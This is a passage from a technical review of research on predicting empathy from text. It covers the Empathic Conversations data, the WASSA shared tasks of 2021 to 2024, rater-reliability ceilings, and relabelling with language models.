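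That dataset had 5,457 questions from 84 workers, so it is close in size to *Empathic Conversations*, which has 5,821 turns from 75 workers. New workers made little difference on the largest of the three datasets, which had about 400,000 examples. No writer dominates *Empathic Conversations* as much as in the small dataset. The most active person filled 88 of the 1,000 places in the 500 conversations, or about 9%.

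But the question writers also decided which answer was right, so a writer's habits could directly reveal the answer. In the turn ratings, three people other than the writer score each turn. Recognising the writer therefore helps only if that person tends to write warm or cold turns, which a model can often detect from the words anyway.

Recognising the writer could help a model more on the essays, because the person who writes the text also gives the rating. Some people often use the top of Batson's scale and others rarely do. Suppose 30% of the variation in self-reported empathy lies between people. A program that recognised every writer and predicted that person's average would then reach a correlation of √.30, or .55, which is close to RoBERTa's .560. No program could recognise all 75 people from short essays, so .55 is an upper limit for this method under that assumption. Vettigli and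 Sorgente found that a linear model did no worse on news-story messages from new writers. However, those writers had contributed only five messages each, while the 75 people here wrote an average of 13 essays each.

Amini and colleagues tested how sharing conversations between training and test data affects models that predict the function of the next turn, such as a question or an offer. They placed some turns from the test dialogues in the training data, which noticeably changed the predictions of a classifier based on word counts. The classifier tended to copy the previous turn's label, which helped when the function stayed the same and hurt when it changed. A fine-tuned RoBERTa showed no detectable effect from having the previous turn in training, though it did benefit from the exposure in a more diffuse way on one dataset, which contained recorded meetings.

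This is somewhat reassuring about RoBERTa, but Amini and colleagues point out that failing to detect an effect doesn't show there is none. Their labels also describe what a turn does and don't depend on how generous a rater is. In the 2022 data, a lenient annotator raises the ratings of a whole conversation, which would produce the kind of diffuse gain that RoBERTa showed on the meetings.

Omitaomu and colleagues could have avoided much of this by splitting the data by article. Holding out 15 of the 100 articles would have given 75 test conversations on topics the model had never seen, with no turns from the same conversation in training. Splitting by person as well would mean discarding every conversation with one partner on each side of the split. That would be about a third of all conversations if 15 of the 75 people went into the test set and everyone chatted with everyone equally.

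### One split, best runs and wide margins

All the scores come from a single random split of the data, and Omitaomu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They trained each recurrent network five times and RoBERTa three times on average, from different starting points, and reported the best result. They do not say whether they chose the best run by its development score or its test score.

If the best runs were chosen by test score, the reported figures are a little too high. With a standard deviation of .02 between runs, the best of five runs will on average score about .023 above the mean, and the best of three about .017 above it. A difference of .023 is small compared with RoBERTa's lead, but it is more than half of the .038 improvement in empathy prediction from adding the ratings.

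One can work out rough margins from the size of the test sets.

| Score | Test cases | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, observed empathy, .575 | 873 turns | .53 to .62 |
| RoBERTa, observed empathy, .771 | 873 turns | .74 to .80 |
| RoBERTa, self-reported empathy, .560 | 300 essays | .48 to .63 |
| RoBERTa, distress, .665 | 300 essays | .60 to .72 |

The true margins must be wider, because these intervals treat every case as independent even though turns from one conversation resemble each other, as do essays by one person. To account for this, Wen and colleagues resample whole dialogues when they estimate uncertainty. They also train each model from three starting points and keep all three sets of predictions. The 2022 design would have allowed both steps.

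### Which person was easier to predict?

Omitaomu and colleagues contradict themselves about which partner ratings are easier to predict. Their table lists .268 under "Person 1", the person who opened the chat, and .115 under "Person 2". Next to the table, they write that the perceived empathy of Person 2 is more predictable. In their discussion, they write that the model performs much better on Person 1, and suggest this is because Person 1 is less empathic on average.

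The headings probably cause the confusion, since "Person 1" could be the person who gave the rating or the person who received it. If it means the giver, the .268 is for ratings that openers gave to their partners, which agrees with the remark next to the table, but the explanation in the discussion then concerns the wrong person. If it means the receiver, the explanation fits but the remark does not. The self-reports weakly favour the first reading, because the second person's own feelings matched their partner's rating better than the opener's did (.35 against .125).

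The gap may not matter much, because it could easily be due to chance. If the test set had 75 conversations, assuming the same 15% share as for the turns, the confidence intervals would run from about .04 to .47 for the higher score and from −.12 to .33 for the lower one. If there were no real difference between the two people, a gap this large would still arise about one time in three. The lower score is also compatible with a model that has learned nothing.

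### A rough check against the ceiling

RoBERTa's turn-level scores are high enough to compare with the best that the noise in the ratings should allow. The check uses the alphas from the annotation as if they were the reliability of a single rater, so its results are approximate. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

$$\text{reliability of the average}=\frac{k\,\alpha}{1+(k-1)\,\alpha}$$

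For observed empathy, with three raters and an alpha of .274, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average rating a reliability of .822/1.548, or about .53. The highest correlation one would expect from a perfect model is the square root of that, about .73. RoBERTa scored .771, which is higher than that.

| Label | Alpha | Reliability of three raters' average | Approximate ceiling for r | RoBERTa |
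|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed empathy | .274 | .53 | .73 | .771 |
| Self-disclosure | .335 | .60 | .78 | .769 |
| Emotional intensity | .389 | .66 | .81 | .814 |
| Emotional polarity | .442 | .70 | .84 | .812 |

RoBERTa scores above the ceiling for empathy and within .03 of it for the other three. Taken literally, these scores mean the model is nearly perfect. That is hard to believe, partly because the annotators could see the earlier turns, while the model, as far as Omitaomu and colleagues describe it, read one turn at a time. It would have had to interpret "Yeah, same here" without knowing what the speaker was agreeing with.

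The problem most likely lies in the alphas. They are averages of figures calculated within each conversation, so they leave out the annotators' ability to tell a warm conversation from a cold one. RoBERTa's correlation is calculated over turns from all conversations, so it does reflect the model's ability to make that distinction. Only a modest correction is needed. If alpha for empathy across all conversations were .33 instead of .274, the ceiling would be .77.

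Omitaomu and colleagues report an overall alpha of .492, which would give a ceiling of .86. But this alpha seems to pool all four qualities, so it could partly reflect annotators agreeing that people disclose little and that the emotion is strong, even if they disagree about individual turns. They don't report alpha for empathy alone, across conversations and without filtering.

The ceiling also assumes that annotators' errors are random. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) uses simulations to compare random errors with systematic ones. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 examples with known true labels, corrupted the labels as a human annotator might, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it did not learn the noise. When the simulated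 annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score on the corrupted test labels was higher than its real accuracy, in some cases even when agreement between annotators was above .8.

Something similar could happen with empathy. Suppose one worker gives a 4 to every turn that contains "so sad", while the other two judge each turn on its merits. The three will often disagree, which lowers alpha and the estimated ceiling. But the worker's habit depends on the words, so a model can learn it and gain a little correlation that the formula rules out. Because the same workers annotated many conversations, their habits would appear in both the training and the test turns.

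The random split makes this worse. If a strict trio rated one conversation and a lenient trio another, part of the difference between their ratings has nothing to do with the speakers, but a model that recognises the topic can still predict that part. Chance may also have contributed, since the lower end of RoBERTa's interval, .74, is almost at the ceiling, and the interval doesn't account for similarity between turns or for choosing the best run.

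If the alphas are too low, RoBERTa's .771 is real and the model may still have room to improve. If RoBERTa learned the workers' habits or the topics, the score would fall on new conversations. *WASSA 2023 Shared Task* (Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of .660 for empathy using the same training method on a separate test set, which suggests that the split or the choice of run had inflated the earlier score somewhat.

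### Ratings of turns and ratings by partners

Omitaomu and colleagues conclude that their data are sufficient for modelling empathy. This is fair for observed empathy, even if the reported scores are much too high, but not for perceived empathy, where the best correlation was .268.

The gap between .771 for observed empathy and .268 for perceived empathy exaggerates the difference between the two tasks, since the first score is RoBERTa's and the second is the recurrent network's. The recurrent network scored .575 on observed empathy and .268 and .115 on perceived empathy. Observed empathy also had more training data, about 4,000 turns. With the same split, 500 conversations would give only 350 ratings of perceived empathy for each of the two people.

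Still, the weaknesses described above do little to explain this gap. A random split should also help a model predict the partner's rating, because the same 75 people rated one another repeatedly and a model could learn to recognise generous raters. Stronger models have not closed the gap. Pereira and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on whole conversations and reached .19 on their test set.

Noise in the partner's rating cannot fully explain the low score, because even if that single rating had a reliability of .5, a perfect model could still reach a correlation of about .71. Either 350 conversations are too few to learn what partners respond to, or much of what they respond to is not in the text.

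## Shared tasks on held-out data, 2021 to 2024

In a shared task, the organisers publish labelled training data and an unlabelled test set, then score every team's predictions with the same script. This prevents teams from picking whichever model happens to do best on the test set. From 2021 to 2024, the WASSA workshop on sentiment and emotion in text ran four shared tasks on empathy.

The fourth and most recent shared task took place at the 14th workshop in August 2024. The next workshop, the 15th Workshop on Computational Approaches to Subjectivity, Sentiment & Social Media Analysis (WASSA), was in March 2026, and the organizers announced in the call for papers that it would have no shared task. The chairs dedicated its proceedings to Shabnam Tafreshi, who had helped to run all four shared tasks.

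### Tracks and data

Each task had several tracks, one for each kind of label, and teams chose which to enter. All four years had an essay track, in which teams predicted a writer's self-reported empathy and distress from a message about a news story. The official score was the average of the two Pearson correlations. The 2023 task added a track for conversation turns, scored by the average correlation for observed empathy, emotional intensity and polarity. The 2024 task added a track for perceived empathy. Other tracks covered emotion labels, personality and trait empathy.

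| Year | Essays (training / development / test) | Conversations | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | 1,860 / 270 / 525 | none | none |
| 2023 | 792 / 208 / 100 | 396 / 104 / 50 | 9,176 / 2,000 / 1,425 |
| 2024 | 1,000 / 66 / 83 | 500 / 33 / 67 | 11,166 / 990 / 2,316 |

The first two tasks used the same data, split the same way (Barriere, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022, *WASSA 2022 Shared Task*). The training set was the 1,860 essays that Buechel and colleagues collected, and the development and test sets came from the essays that Tafreshi and colleagues added in 2021. Slides by Barriere and colleagues list 372 writers in the training set, 54 in the development set and 105 in the test set, or five essays per writer. So no writer's essays appeared in more than one set.

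In 2023 the organisers moved to *Empathic Conversations*. They used the 500 original conversations for training and development and another 50 for testing. Barriere and colleagues' report on that year's task gives 386 training and 114 development conversations, but the organisers' slides, *WASSA ST 2023* (2023), give 396 and 104. The slides are probably right, because each conversation comes with two essays, and the 792 training and 208 development essays make 396 and 104 pairs.

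The 2024 task used all 500 original conversations for training and new data for development and testing. *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) lists 83 people in the development set and 34 in the test set. But 83 people can't have written the development set's 66 essays, so the two counts of people may have been swapped.

### The scores

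| Track | Year | Teams | Best team, average r | Organisers' RoBERTa baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2021 | 4 | .545 | – |
| Essays | 2022 | 10 | .540 | – |
| Essays | 2023 | 9 | .418 | .555 |
| Essays | 2024 | 7 | .453 | .553 |
| Turns | 2023 | 9 | .758 | .711 |
| Turns | 2024 | 9 | .626 | .586 |
| Perceived empathy | 2024 | 4 | .193 | .023 |

On the essays, a fairly small model that the organisers trained for comparison beat every team in both years. On the turns, the best teams beat the baseline by .04 to .05. On perceived empathy, no system's correlation differed significantly from zero.

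In a summary table comparing essay scores across years, Giorgi and colleagues give the 2018 model of Buechel and colleagues an average of .242. Their own text gives .404 for empathy and .444 for distress, as the original paper does, and those average .424, so the digits seem to have been transposed. Readers who rely on the table would see a gain of .303 over three years, to .545, instead of .121. Even the corrected comparison is approximate, because the 2018 scores come from cross-validation rather than a separate test set.

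Barriere and colleagues looked at individual errors on the 2022 test set, which gives some idea of what a correlation of about .54 means in practice. For empathy, the best system came within one point of the writer's own rating on 67% of the essays. Among its worst errors, it predicted 3.65 for a writer who was horrified that police officers had tortured a man and rated their empathy 7. It predicted 3.67 for another who was angry that governments and companies "throw away lives" to protect profits and rated their empathy 1.

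A third writer had read about police catching a runaway emu and hoped the bird "got a stern talking to when it got home". The system predicted 2.47, but the writer's own rating was 6. Barriere and colleagues suggest that models struggle when a writer feels empathy without distress or the reverse. That fits this case, and there may also be a simpler reason. Batson's empathy items include "warm" and "tender", and a funny story about a bird can make someone feel both even if it involves no suffering.

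### What 83 essays can tell

The 2024 essay scores rest on 83 essays, so they carry wide margins. To calculate a confidence interval for a correlation, one first converts r into a number z whose sampling error is roughly normal, a step known as Fisher's transformation:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The baseline's correlation for empathy was .629, with a 95% confidence interval from .48 to .74. The interval was calculated with Fisher's transformation, which gives z = .740. With 83 essays, the standard error is 1/√(83 − 3), or .112, so the limits for z are .740 ± .219, or .521 and .959, which convert back to correlations of .48 and .74.

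The smallest correlation that counts as significantly different from zero at the 5% level comes from the t distribution:

$$r_{\min}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}}=\frac{1.99}{\sqrt{3.96+81}}\approx .22$$

| Score | Test cases | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 baseline, empathy, .629 | 83 essays | .48 to .74 |
| Best 2024 team (RU), empathy, .523 | 83 essays | .35 to .66 |
| 2024 baseline, distress, .477 | 83 essays | .29 to .63 |
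| RU, distress, .383 | 83 essays | .18 to .55 |
| Best 2023 team (NCUEE-NLP), empathy, .415 | 100 essays | .24 to .57 |
| 2021 winner (PVG), empathy, .517 | 525 essays | .45 to .58 |

These intervals are slightly too narrow if some people wrote several of the test essays. Even so, they are wide enough to cast doubt on Giorgi and colleagues' comparison of the best team of 2024 (.453) with the best team of 2023 (.418), which they note it outperformed. The two teams predicted different essays by different people, and with about a hundred essays on each side, a gap of .035 is far too small to show a real difference.

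The baseline's lead over the teams is better supported, although no single comparison would settle it. In 2024 it was ahead of RU by about .11 on empathy and .09 on distress, and differences of that size could easily be luck. But the baseline came first for both labels in both years, on two separate test sets and against sixteen entries in all, which is less likely to be luck than a lead in one year.

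### Why a plain baseline won the essay track

The baseline is RoBERTa-base with a regression output, close to the model that Omitaomu and colleagues had used. The organisers trained one copy for empathy and one for distress and kept the version that did best on the development set. Unusually, they also trained on data from earlier tasks. In 2023 they added the 2022 task's training essays, the 1,860 messages from 2018, which raised the total from 792 essays to 2,652. In 2024 they added the 2022 and 2023 training data, but the 2024 training set already included the 2023 essays, so the new material was again the 1,860 older messages.

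The teams could have done the same, because the rules allowed any additional data. The organisers do not mention a team that did in either year.

Barriere and colleagues (2023) and Giorgi and colleagues both attribute the baseline's success to the extra data, but neither group reports results for the same baseline without the older essays. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) come close to this test in *HIT-SCIR at WASSA 2023*. For the essay track, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, but without the older essays.

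| RoBERTa-base on the 2023 test essays | Training essays | Empathy | Distress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 792 | .329 | .355 | .342 |
| Organisers' baseline | 2,652 | .536 | .575 | .555 |

Another difference is that Lu and colleagues trained a single model to predict both labels, because the two correlated at .63 in the training essays, whereas the organisers trained separate models. This choice seems unlikely to explain a gap of .21, so most of the gap probably comes from the data.

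The older data may have helped more by adding people than by adding essays. The 792 essays from 2023 came from 41 writers, about 19 each, while the older 1,860 came from 372 writers, five each. A model trained on only 41 people can learn their habits in using the scale, which don't help it predict anyone else's scores. The 2021 results are consistent with this. The winning team had 1,860 essays by 372 people and reached .545 on new writers, about the same as the baseline's .555 with 2,652 essays by about 413 people. The test sets differ, so this is suggestive at best, but more data of this kind may not help much beyond a few hundred writers.

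#### Does the older data overlap with the test sets?

Nothing in the reports suggests that any essay appears in both the older training data and a later test set. Crowd workers wrote the older messages for the 2018 study, and the later test essays come from conversations that the organisers collected for *Empathic Conversations* and its extensions. It is unknown whether any workers from 2018 came back for a later study, but they could have, because both studies recruited on the same crowdsourcing site.

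The news articles overlap. Omitaomu and colleagues chose their 100 articles from the 418 that the 2018 participants had read, and Barriere and colleagues describe the test conversations as about the same 100. If the older messages are spread evenly across the 418 articles, about 445 of them concern these 100. So the baseline could have learned how other readers reacted to the story a test essay is about.

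However, the teams had this advantage too. Their 792 training essays also covered the 100 articles, with about eight essays per article. The older messages add another four or five per article, which helps, but seems unlikely to raise a correlation from .34 to .55.

#### Comparison with the 2022 paper

Omitaomu and colleagues reported .560 for empathy and .665 for distress on essays from the same dataset, an average of .61. The best team in 2023 scored .418, but the data differed in several ways, so the gap does not by itself show that performance fell sharply.

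| | Training essays | Test essays | Test writers | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitaomu and colleagues, 2022 | 600 | 300 | from the same 75 people as the training essays | .61 |
| 2021 winner | 1,860 | 525 | 105 new people | .545 |
| Best 2023 team | 792 | 100 | 65 people, from a later collection | .418 |
| 2023 baseline | 2,652 | 100 | the same 65 people | .555 |
| 2024 baseline | about 2,860 | 83 | another new collection | .553 |

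The 2022 paper also reported the best of several training runs on a random split, with the problems that come with one.

Lu and colleagues' essay model averaged .657 on the 2023 development essays and .342 on the test essays. Only the development essays come from the original 500 conversations. Other teams' scores also dropped. Lu and colleagues suspect that the development and test data differ and that their model had overfitted to the development set. They tried up to 18 combinations of settings and kept the best, but that kind of selection usually inflates a score by a few hundredths, much less than the drop of about .3.

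Writers shared between the training and development sets may not explain the drop in accuracy either. The 41 training writers and 34 development writers add up to the 75 people in the original dataset, which suggests that the organisers kept the two groups separate. If so, something else changed between the original collection and the later one, perhaps the kind of worker who signed up or how they used the scale. Models trained only on the original collection lost much of their accuracy outside it, while a model also trained on text from several hundred older writers kept most of it.

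### How the best systems read a turn

In the 2023 turn track, Lu and colleagues came first on all three labels, with .852 for polarity, .714 for intensity and .708 for observed empathy. They used DeBERTa, a later model related to RoBERTa, in versions with 900 million and 1.5 billion weights, compared with about 125 million in RoBERTa-base.

Their method supplies context by giving the model, for each turn, the few turns before it, a marker, the turn itself, another marker, and the same number of turns after it. With a window of one, the input for scoring Keith's "Yeah, same here" is Marta's remark about crying, Keith's words and Marta's next turn. Like DialogueGCN, the method needs later turns, so it suits only finished conversations.

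Lu and colleagues trained models with different window sizes and compared them on the development set. The best size depended on the label.

| Label | Effect of a larger window | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intensity | the correlation fell as the window grew | windows of three turns or fewer |
| Emotional polarity | any context beat none, but very long windows hurt the largest model | moderate windows |
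| Observed empathy | small windows did worse | windows of five turns or more |

This makes sense because how strongly someone feels is usually plain from their own words, whether "same here" is positive or negative depends on the previous turn or two, and whether a reply is empathic depends on what the other person has been saying for a while. The result fits the idea behind EPITOME, that a reply is empathic towards something, better than EPITOME's own modest ablation results did. However, it comes from one development set, and Lu and colleagues present it as a chart of a single model's scores.

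They then averaged many models. To choose which to include, they divided the development set into 21 groups by the speakers' gender, education, race and age, and dropped the models whose accuracy varied most between groups. They reasoned that a model that works equally well for different kinds of people is more likely to work for new ones. They do not report how much the averaging or the filtering improved the results, so it is unclear how much of their lead over the baseline (.047 on average) came from context, model size or the ensemble.

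Wang, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *YNU-HPCC at WASSA-2023 Shared Task 1*, came second with .730. They also used DeBERTa but trained it with LoRA, which makes it practical to adapt a large model on modest hardware by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Two other teams used models designed for conversations, one of them based on Kim and Vossen's EmoBERTa. Barriere and colleagues concluded that such models could not compete with one ten times the size that simply takes a window of text as input.

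The 2024 winner was ConText, the team of Pereira and colleagues, with an average of .626. Its system represents each turn by a "history-dependent embedding", for which the transformer reads the turn along with some of the turns before it, so the vector for the same words changes with what came earlier. The team Chinchunmei came second at .623 by fine-tuning Llama, a large language model from Meta with billions of weights. With 2,316 test turns, a gap of .003 is too small to separate the two systems. So on this track, a model many times larger did no better than a well-trained transformer of the older kind, at least when both had the same eleven thousand training turns.

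All the scores were lower than in 2023. Eight of the ten 2023 entries, counting the baseline, scored above ConText's .626. The 2024 test set must have been harder to predict, rather than the teams worse, because the baseline fell almost as much (from .711 to .586) as the best score (from .758 to .626). The organisers had trained the baseline in nearly the same way as in 2023, on slightly more data.

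The 2024 baseline's scores of .417 for intensity, .646 for polarity and .694 for empathy look odd. Every team with a competitive average did worst on empathy and best on polarity, and none exceeded .582 on empathy. Either the baseline was unusually strong on the label that everyone else found hardest, or the three numbers appear in the wrong order. The order doesn't affect the average, but the claim that the baseline beat all the teams on observed empathy holds only if the order is right.

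### What extra information added

Besides the text, the organisers gave teams each essay writer's age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, along with personality and, in some years, trait empathy scores. There was some reason to expect these to help. EmpathBERT, a 2021 model by Guda, Garimella and Chhaya that Barriere and colleagues cite, fine-tuned BERT together with facts such as the writer's education, income and age to predict empathy and distress on the news-story messages.

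The first two tasks share a test set, so their scores can be compared directly. The 2021 winner, *PVG at WASSA 2021* (2021), averaged .545 with a multi-input, multi-task transformer. The model took in the writer's background and questionnaire scores as well as the essay, and learned to predict emotion labels alongside empathy. The 2022 winner, from a team at Indiana University, averaged .540 with separate RoBERTa-large models for empathy and distress.

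The organisers of the 2022 task gave conflicting accounts of the winning system. In their published report, Barriere and colleagues write that the system added phrases such as "Age is 25, young adult" to the essay, and they conclude that background information had a significant impact. In their slides, they write that the winner left this information out because it made the results worse. The slides are more likely to be right, since the team called its own paper a text-only approach, and Lu and colleagues followed its example a year later. If so, a text-only model came within .005 of one that used everything available.

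Lu and colleagues also checked the 2023 training essays and found no significant correlation between either label and gender, education, race, age or income. With 41 writers, a correlation would have to reach about .31 to be significant, so this result is weak evidence against the smaller effects one would expect. A 2022 team tried to predict personality and trait empathy from background information alone and averaged correlations of .047 and .076, respectively.

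Using more of each person's writing helped predict traits. The best 2022 system predicted personality separately from each essay, although a person's five essays share one personality score. When the organisers averaged its predictions over each writer's essays, the correlation for personality rose from .230 to .306 and the one for trait empathy from .255 to .331. This averaging required no change to the model and gained more than most of the modelling ideas in these tasks. It doesn't directly apply to state empathy, which can differ from one essay to the next.

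For 2024, Giorgi and colleagues describe two kinds of feature drawn from theories of empathy. One team used a language model to label metaphors, idioms and hyperbole in each turn, reasoning that people use figurative language when they feel strongly. This was presumably EmpatheticFIG, which came third on the turns with .610 and scored .012 on perceived empathy. Another team used large language models to estimate psychological indicators such as perspective-taking, sympathy and compassion, then predicted observed empathy from them. A person can read these indicators and see why a turn scored as it did. But the findings report contains no ablation for either kind of feature, and neither team beat ConText, which used only the conversation.

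Several teams tried data augmentation, creating artificial training examples from real ones. Wang and colleagues used back-translation, which paraphrases a text by machine-translating it into another language and back. Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase essays with rare emotion labels, adding over 200 examples for each such label, and found that this worked better than the alternatives they tried. They still came only third on emotion labels, and suspect that the extra examples may have made common emotions slightly harder to recognise.

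Paraphrasing the training data can help a model handle varied wording. But each paraphrase keeps the original writer's empathy rating, so it doesn't add new people, which the training data most lacked. The 1,860 older essays added 372 people with their own ratings, and no other addition from 2021 to 2024 had nearly as large an effect.

The best essay entry of 2024, from Team RU, prompted a large language model with definitions of empathy and distress fitted to this task. It averaged .453, while Chinchunmei's fine-tuned Llama reached .393. A prompted model doesn't learn the habits of 75 particular writers, which may be why it did better on new ones. Team RU's entry still scored .10 below the baseline.

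### Chatbots in the 2024 test set

In the 2024 track for perceived empathy, the team Fraunhofer SIT had the highest correlation, .193, followed by ConText with .191 and Chinchunmei with .172. None of these is statistically significant, since a correlation based on 83 ratings would have to reach .22. The 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from −.02 to .39.

Giorgi and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small test set. Another difficulty was that, for the first time, some people had talked to a chatbot instead of another person. WASSA's *Shared-Task 1* page describes these as conversations with virtual agents based on large language models, held right after the participant had read and reacted to the article. Each of these conversations has only the participant's rating of the chatbot, because the chatbot wasn't asked to rate the participant.

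Giorgi and colleagues do not say how many conversations were of this kind, but the table of data allows an estimate. Suppose every human wrote one essay per conversation. Two people talking then produce two essays, and a person talking to a chatbot produces one. With h conversations between humans and b with a chatbot,

$$h+b=67,\qquad 2h+b=83$$

which gives h = 16 and b = 51. By the same reasoning, the training set (500 conversations, 1,000 essays) and the development set (33 and 66) contain no chatbots at all.

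If that is right, about 51 of the 83 ratings in the test set measure how empathic a chatbot seemed, while the models had learned only from ratings of people. A chatbot of 2024 writes long, polite, grammatical messages, nearly all with a sympathetic phrase. A crowd worker who wrote this way would seem unusually caring, so a model would probably give all the chatbots high scores and do little to distinguish the more caring ones from the rest. The training data also do not show whether the human raters took the chatbots' sympathy at face value.

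The same change may explain part of the drop on the turn track. Annotators rated every turn, presumably including the chatbots'. If both sides wrote the same number of turns and the chatbot conversations were as long as the others, chatbots wrote more than a third of the test turns.

Giorgi and colleagues note that no team distinguished bot data from human data, and they do not report separate scores themselves. Separate scores would show whether the models failed only on chatbots, but they would show little about perceived empathy. Only about 32 of the perceived empathy ratings concern humans, and with 32 ratings a correlation must exceed .35 to be significant, which is higher than any model had scored on this label.

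## Noisy labels or missing information: work on the ceiling, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, the best correlations for self-reported empathy on held-out essays had settled between about .5 and .65, almost regardless of the model. The writers' ratings may be too noisy for any model to predict them much better, or the ratings may be accurate but the essays may not contain enough information about what the writers felt. The difference matters because careful training can compensate for some noise in the ratings, but no method can recover information that isn't in the essays.

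### Replacing suspicious ratings

Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, attribute the ceiling to noisy labels and give two essays as evidence. In the first, the writer's heart "just breaks" for the children killed in a war, yet the writer's empathy score is 1.0. The second lists the facts of a Chinese mining disaster, and its writer's score is 7.0. The large language models Llama 3 (Meta) and GPT-4 (OpenAI) gave the first essay 6.4 and 6.08, respectively, and the second 1.83 and 1.67.

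Their remedy is to have a language model rate every training essay and then choose between its rating and the writer's. The instructions ask for a rating from 1 to 7 on each of Batson's six empathy adjectives, and the average becomes the model's label, y\*. If the writer's own label is y, the model trains on

$$y'=\begin{cases}y^* & \text{if } |y-y^*|>\alpha\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where α is a threshold the researchers set. With a threshold of 4, the war essay's 1.0 becomes 6.4 and the mining essay's 7.0 becomes 1.83. Keith, who rated his empathy 4.5, would keep his own rating even if Llama gave his remark about smoke alarms a 1.5. The group first used this rule in 2024 with the older GPT-3.5, which also received sample answers and facts such as each writer's age, gender and race. The newer version leaves out the personal facts to avoid bias.

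Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on essays from the 2022 and 2024 shared tasks, five times per threshold from different starting points. They tested it on the 83 essays in the 2024 test set without changing the writers' ratings.

| Threshold | Ratings used in training | Median r | Best r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all from Llama | .483 | .504 |
| 2 | mixed | .455 | .519 |
| 3 | mixed | .543 | .571 |
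| 4 | mixed | .589 | .627 |
| 5 | mixed | .551 | .605 |
| 6 | all from the writers | .536 | .597 |

Replacing only the most extreme disagreements raised the median by .053, and the rule also helped with other mixes of training data and with DeBERTa. The gain could come from correcting noisy labels, but it could also come from the use of squared error, which counts one essay that the model misses by 5 points as much as 25 essays that it misses by 1. Removing such essays would help whether the writer had misread the scale or had really felt nothing while typing conventional sympathy. A useful control would be to compare Llama's ratings with dropping those essays or setting their ratings to the average, but Hasan and colleagues don't report one.

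### What a language model's label measures

On the 1,000 training essays from 2024, Llama and GPT-4 agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of .80, but Llama's agreement with the writers was .27 and GPT-4's was .19. Hasan and colleagues take this as a sign that the writers' ratings are noisy. But two readers can agree about what an essay expresses and both be wrong about the person who wrote it. Two language models trained on much of the same web text should be even more likely to agree.

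Three of the co-authors also chose between the two scores for the 20 essays with the largest disagreements, without knowing which score was which. The majority preferred the language model's score for 18 of the essays. However, the judges were asked which score better reflected the empathy expressed in the essay, so they were judging observed empathy, and a score reflecting the writer's private feeling had little chance of being chosen.

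The first row of the table is more informative. If Llama's labels were a cleaner measurement of the same thing, training on them alone should have worked at least as well as training on the writers' ratings, since noise in the test labels hurts both models. It worked less well (.483 against .536), and every threshold from 0 to 2 gave a median below .49, though with 83 essays this is only suggestive. Hasan and colleagues explain the result as a mismatch between the training and test distributions, which is close to saying that the two kinds of label measure different things. If they had also relabelled the test essays, the correlation would probably have gone up a lot, but the model would have been predicting what a reader infers.

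The two targets do overlap, which helps when data are scarce. RoBERTa trained on the 2024 essays alone had a median correlation of .331. Adding the older essays raised it to .485 with the writers' own ratings, .495 with GPT-4's and .513 with Llama's. This is close to the comparison missing from the shared tasks, and it supports the organisers' view that older data explained their baseline's lead. It also suggests that the variety of the older essays mattered more than their writers' own ratings, since the language models' ratings worked just as well.

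Relabelling may not work for every empathy label. *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* (2023) had people rate how alike two personal stories are in the empathy they evoke, and concluded that language models could not replace human annotators on that task. Relabelling may also treat some writers worse than others. Llama's agreement with the writers varied widely by race, age and income, and was negative for Hispanic or Latino writers. Some of these groups are small, and nobody knows whether Llama's ratings or the writers' were wrong. If Llama's were wrong, the rule would overwrite correct ratings, mostly for the groups whose essays Llama rates least accurately.

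### Predicting a score and its uncertainty

UPLME, a 2025 method from the same group, keeps every writer's rating but lets the model rely less on some of them. RoBERTa produces its usual summary vector h, which feeds two output layers, or heads. One predicts the empathy score, μ, and the other predicts a variance, σ², which is the expected squared difference between the writer's rating and μ.

A common way to train such a pair is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, and the beta version multiplies it by one more factor:

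$$L=\big\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\big\rfloor\left(\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

The part in parentheses is the ordinary NLL. If the prediction is 3 points off, the loss is 4.5 with a variance of 1 and 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6 with a variance of 9, so predicting a higher variance lowers the loss. If the prediction is only half a point off, the loss is about 0.13 with a variance of 1 and 1.11 with a variance of 9, so predicting a high variance everywhere would increase the loss on accurate predictions.

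In the ordinary version, an essay's pull on the predicted score is its error divided by the variance, so the essay with an error of 3 and a variance of 9 has a pull of only 0.33. A model can therefore label a difficult essay uncertain early on and never learn from it. The extra factor, which the brackets mark as a fixed number during training, restores some of the pull. With β at 0.5 the factor is 3 and the pull is 1, while with β at 1 the pull is 3, the same as with plain squared error.

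UPLME adds two terms to this loss. One is a variance penalty, which discourages useless uncertainty estimates, such as a variance near zero for every essay. The rival method UCVME, which uses two RoBERTa models, shows why this penalty is needed. Its average predicted uncertainty on the 2024 test essays was .001, although its typical error was 1.3 points. UPLME's average was .268, which is much better but still looks overconfident, because its typical error was also about 1.3.

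The other term, the alignment loss, pulls together the model's vectors for each news article and the essay about it. The idea is presumably that empathic writers take up the story's concerns. But a hostile writer can also stay close to the story.

Finally, UPLME makes four predictions for each essay and averages them. It does this with dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random share of the numbers inside a network to zero so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Researchers normally switch dropout off for prediction, but UPLME leaves it on, so each prediction comes from a slightly different network. The spread between the predictions is another sign of uncertainty.

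The researchers tested the parts by removing or changing them, with three training runs each.

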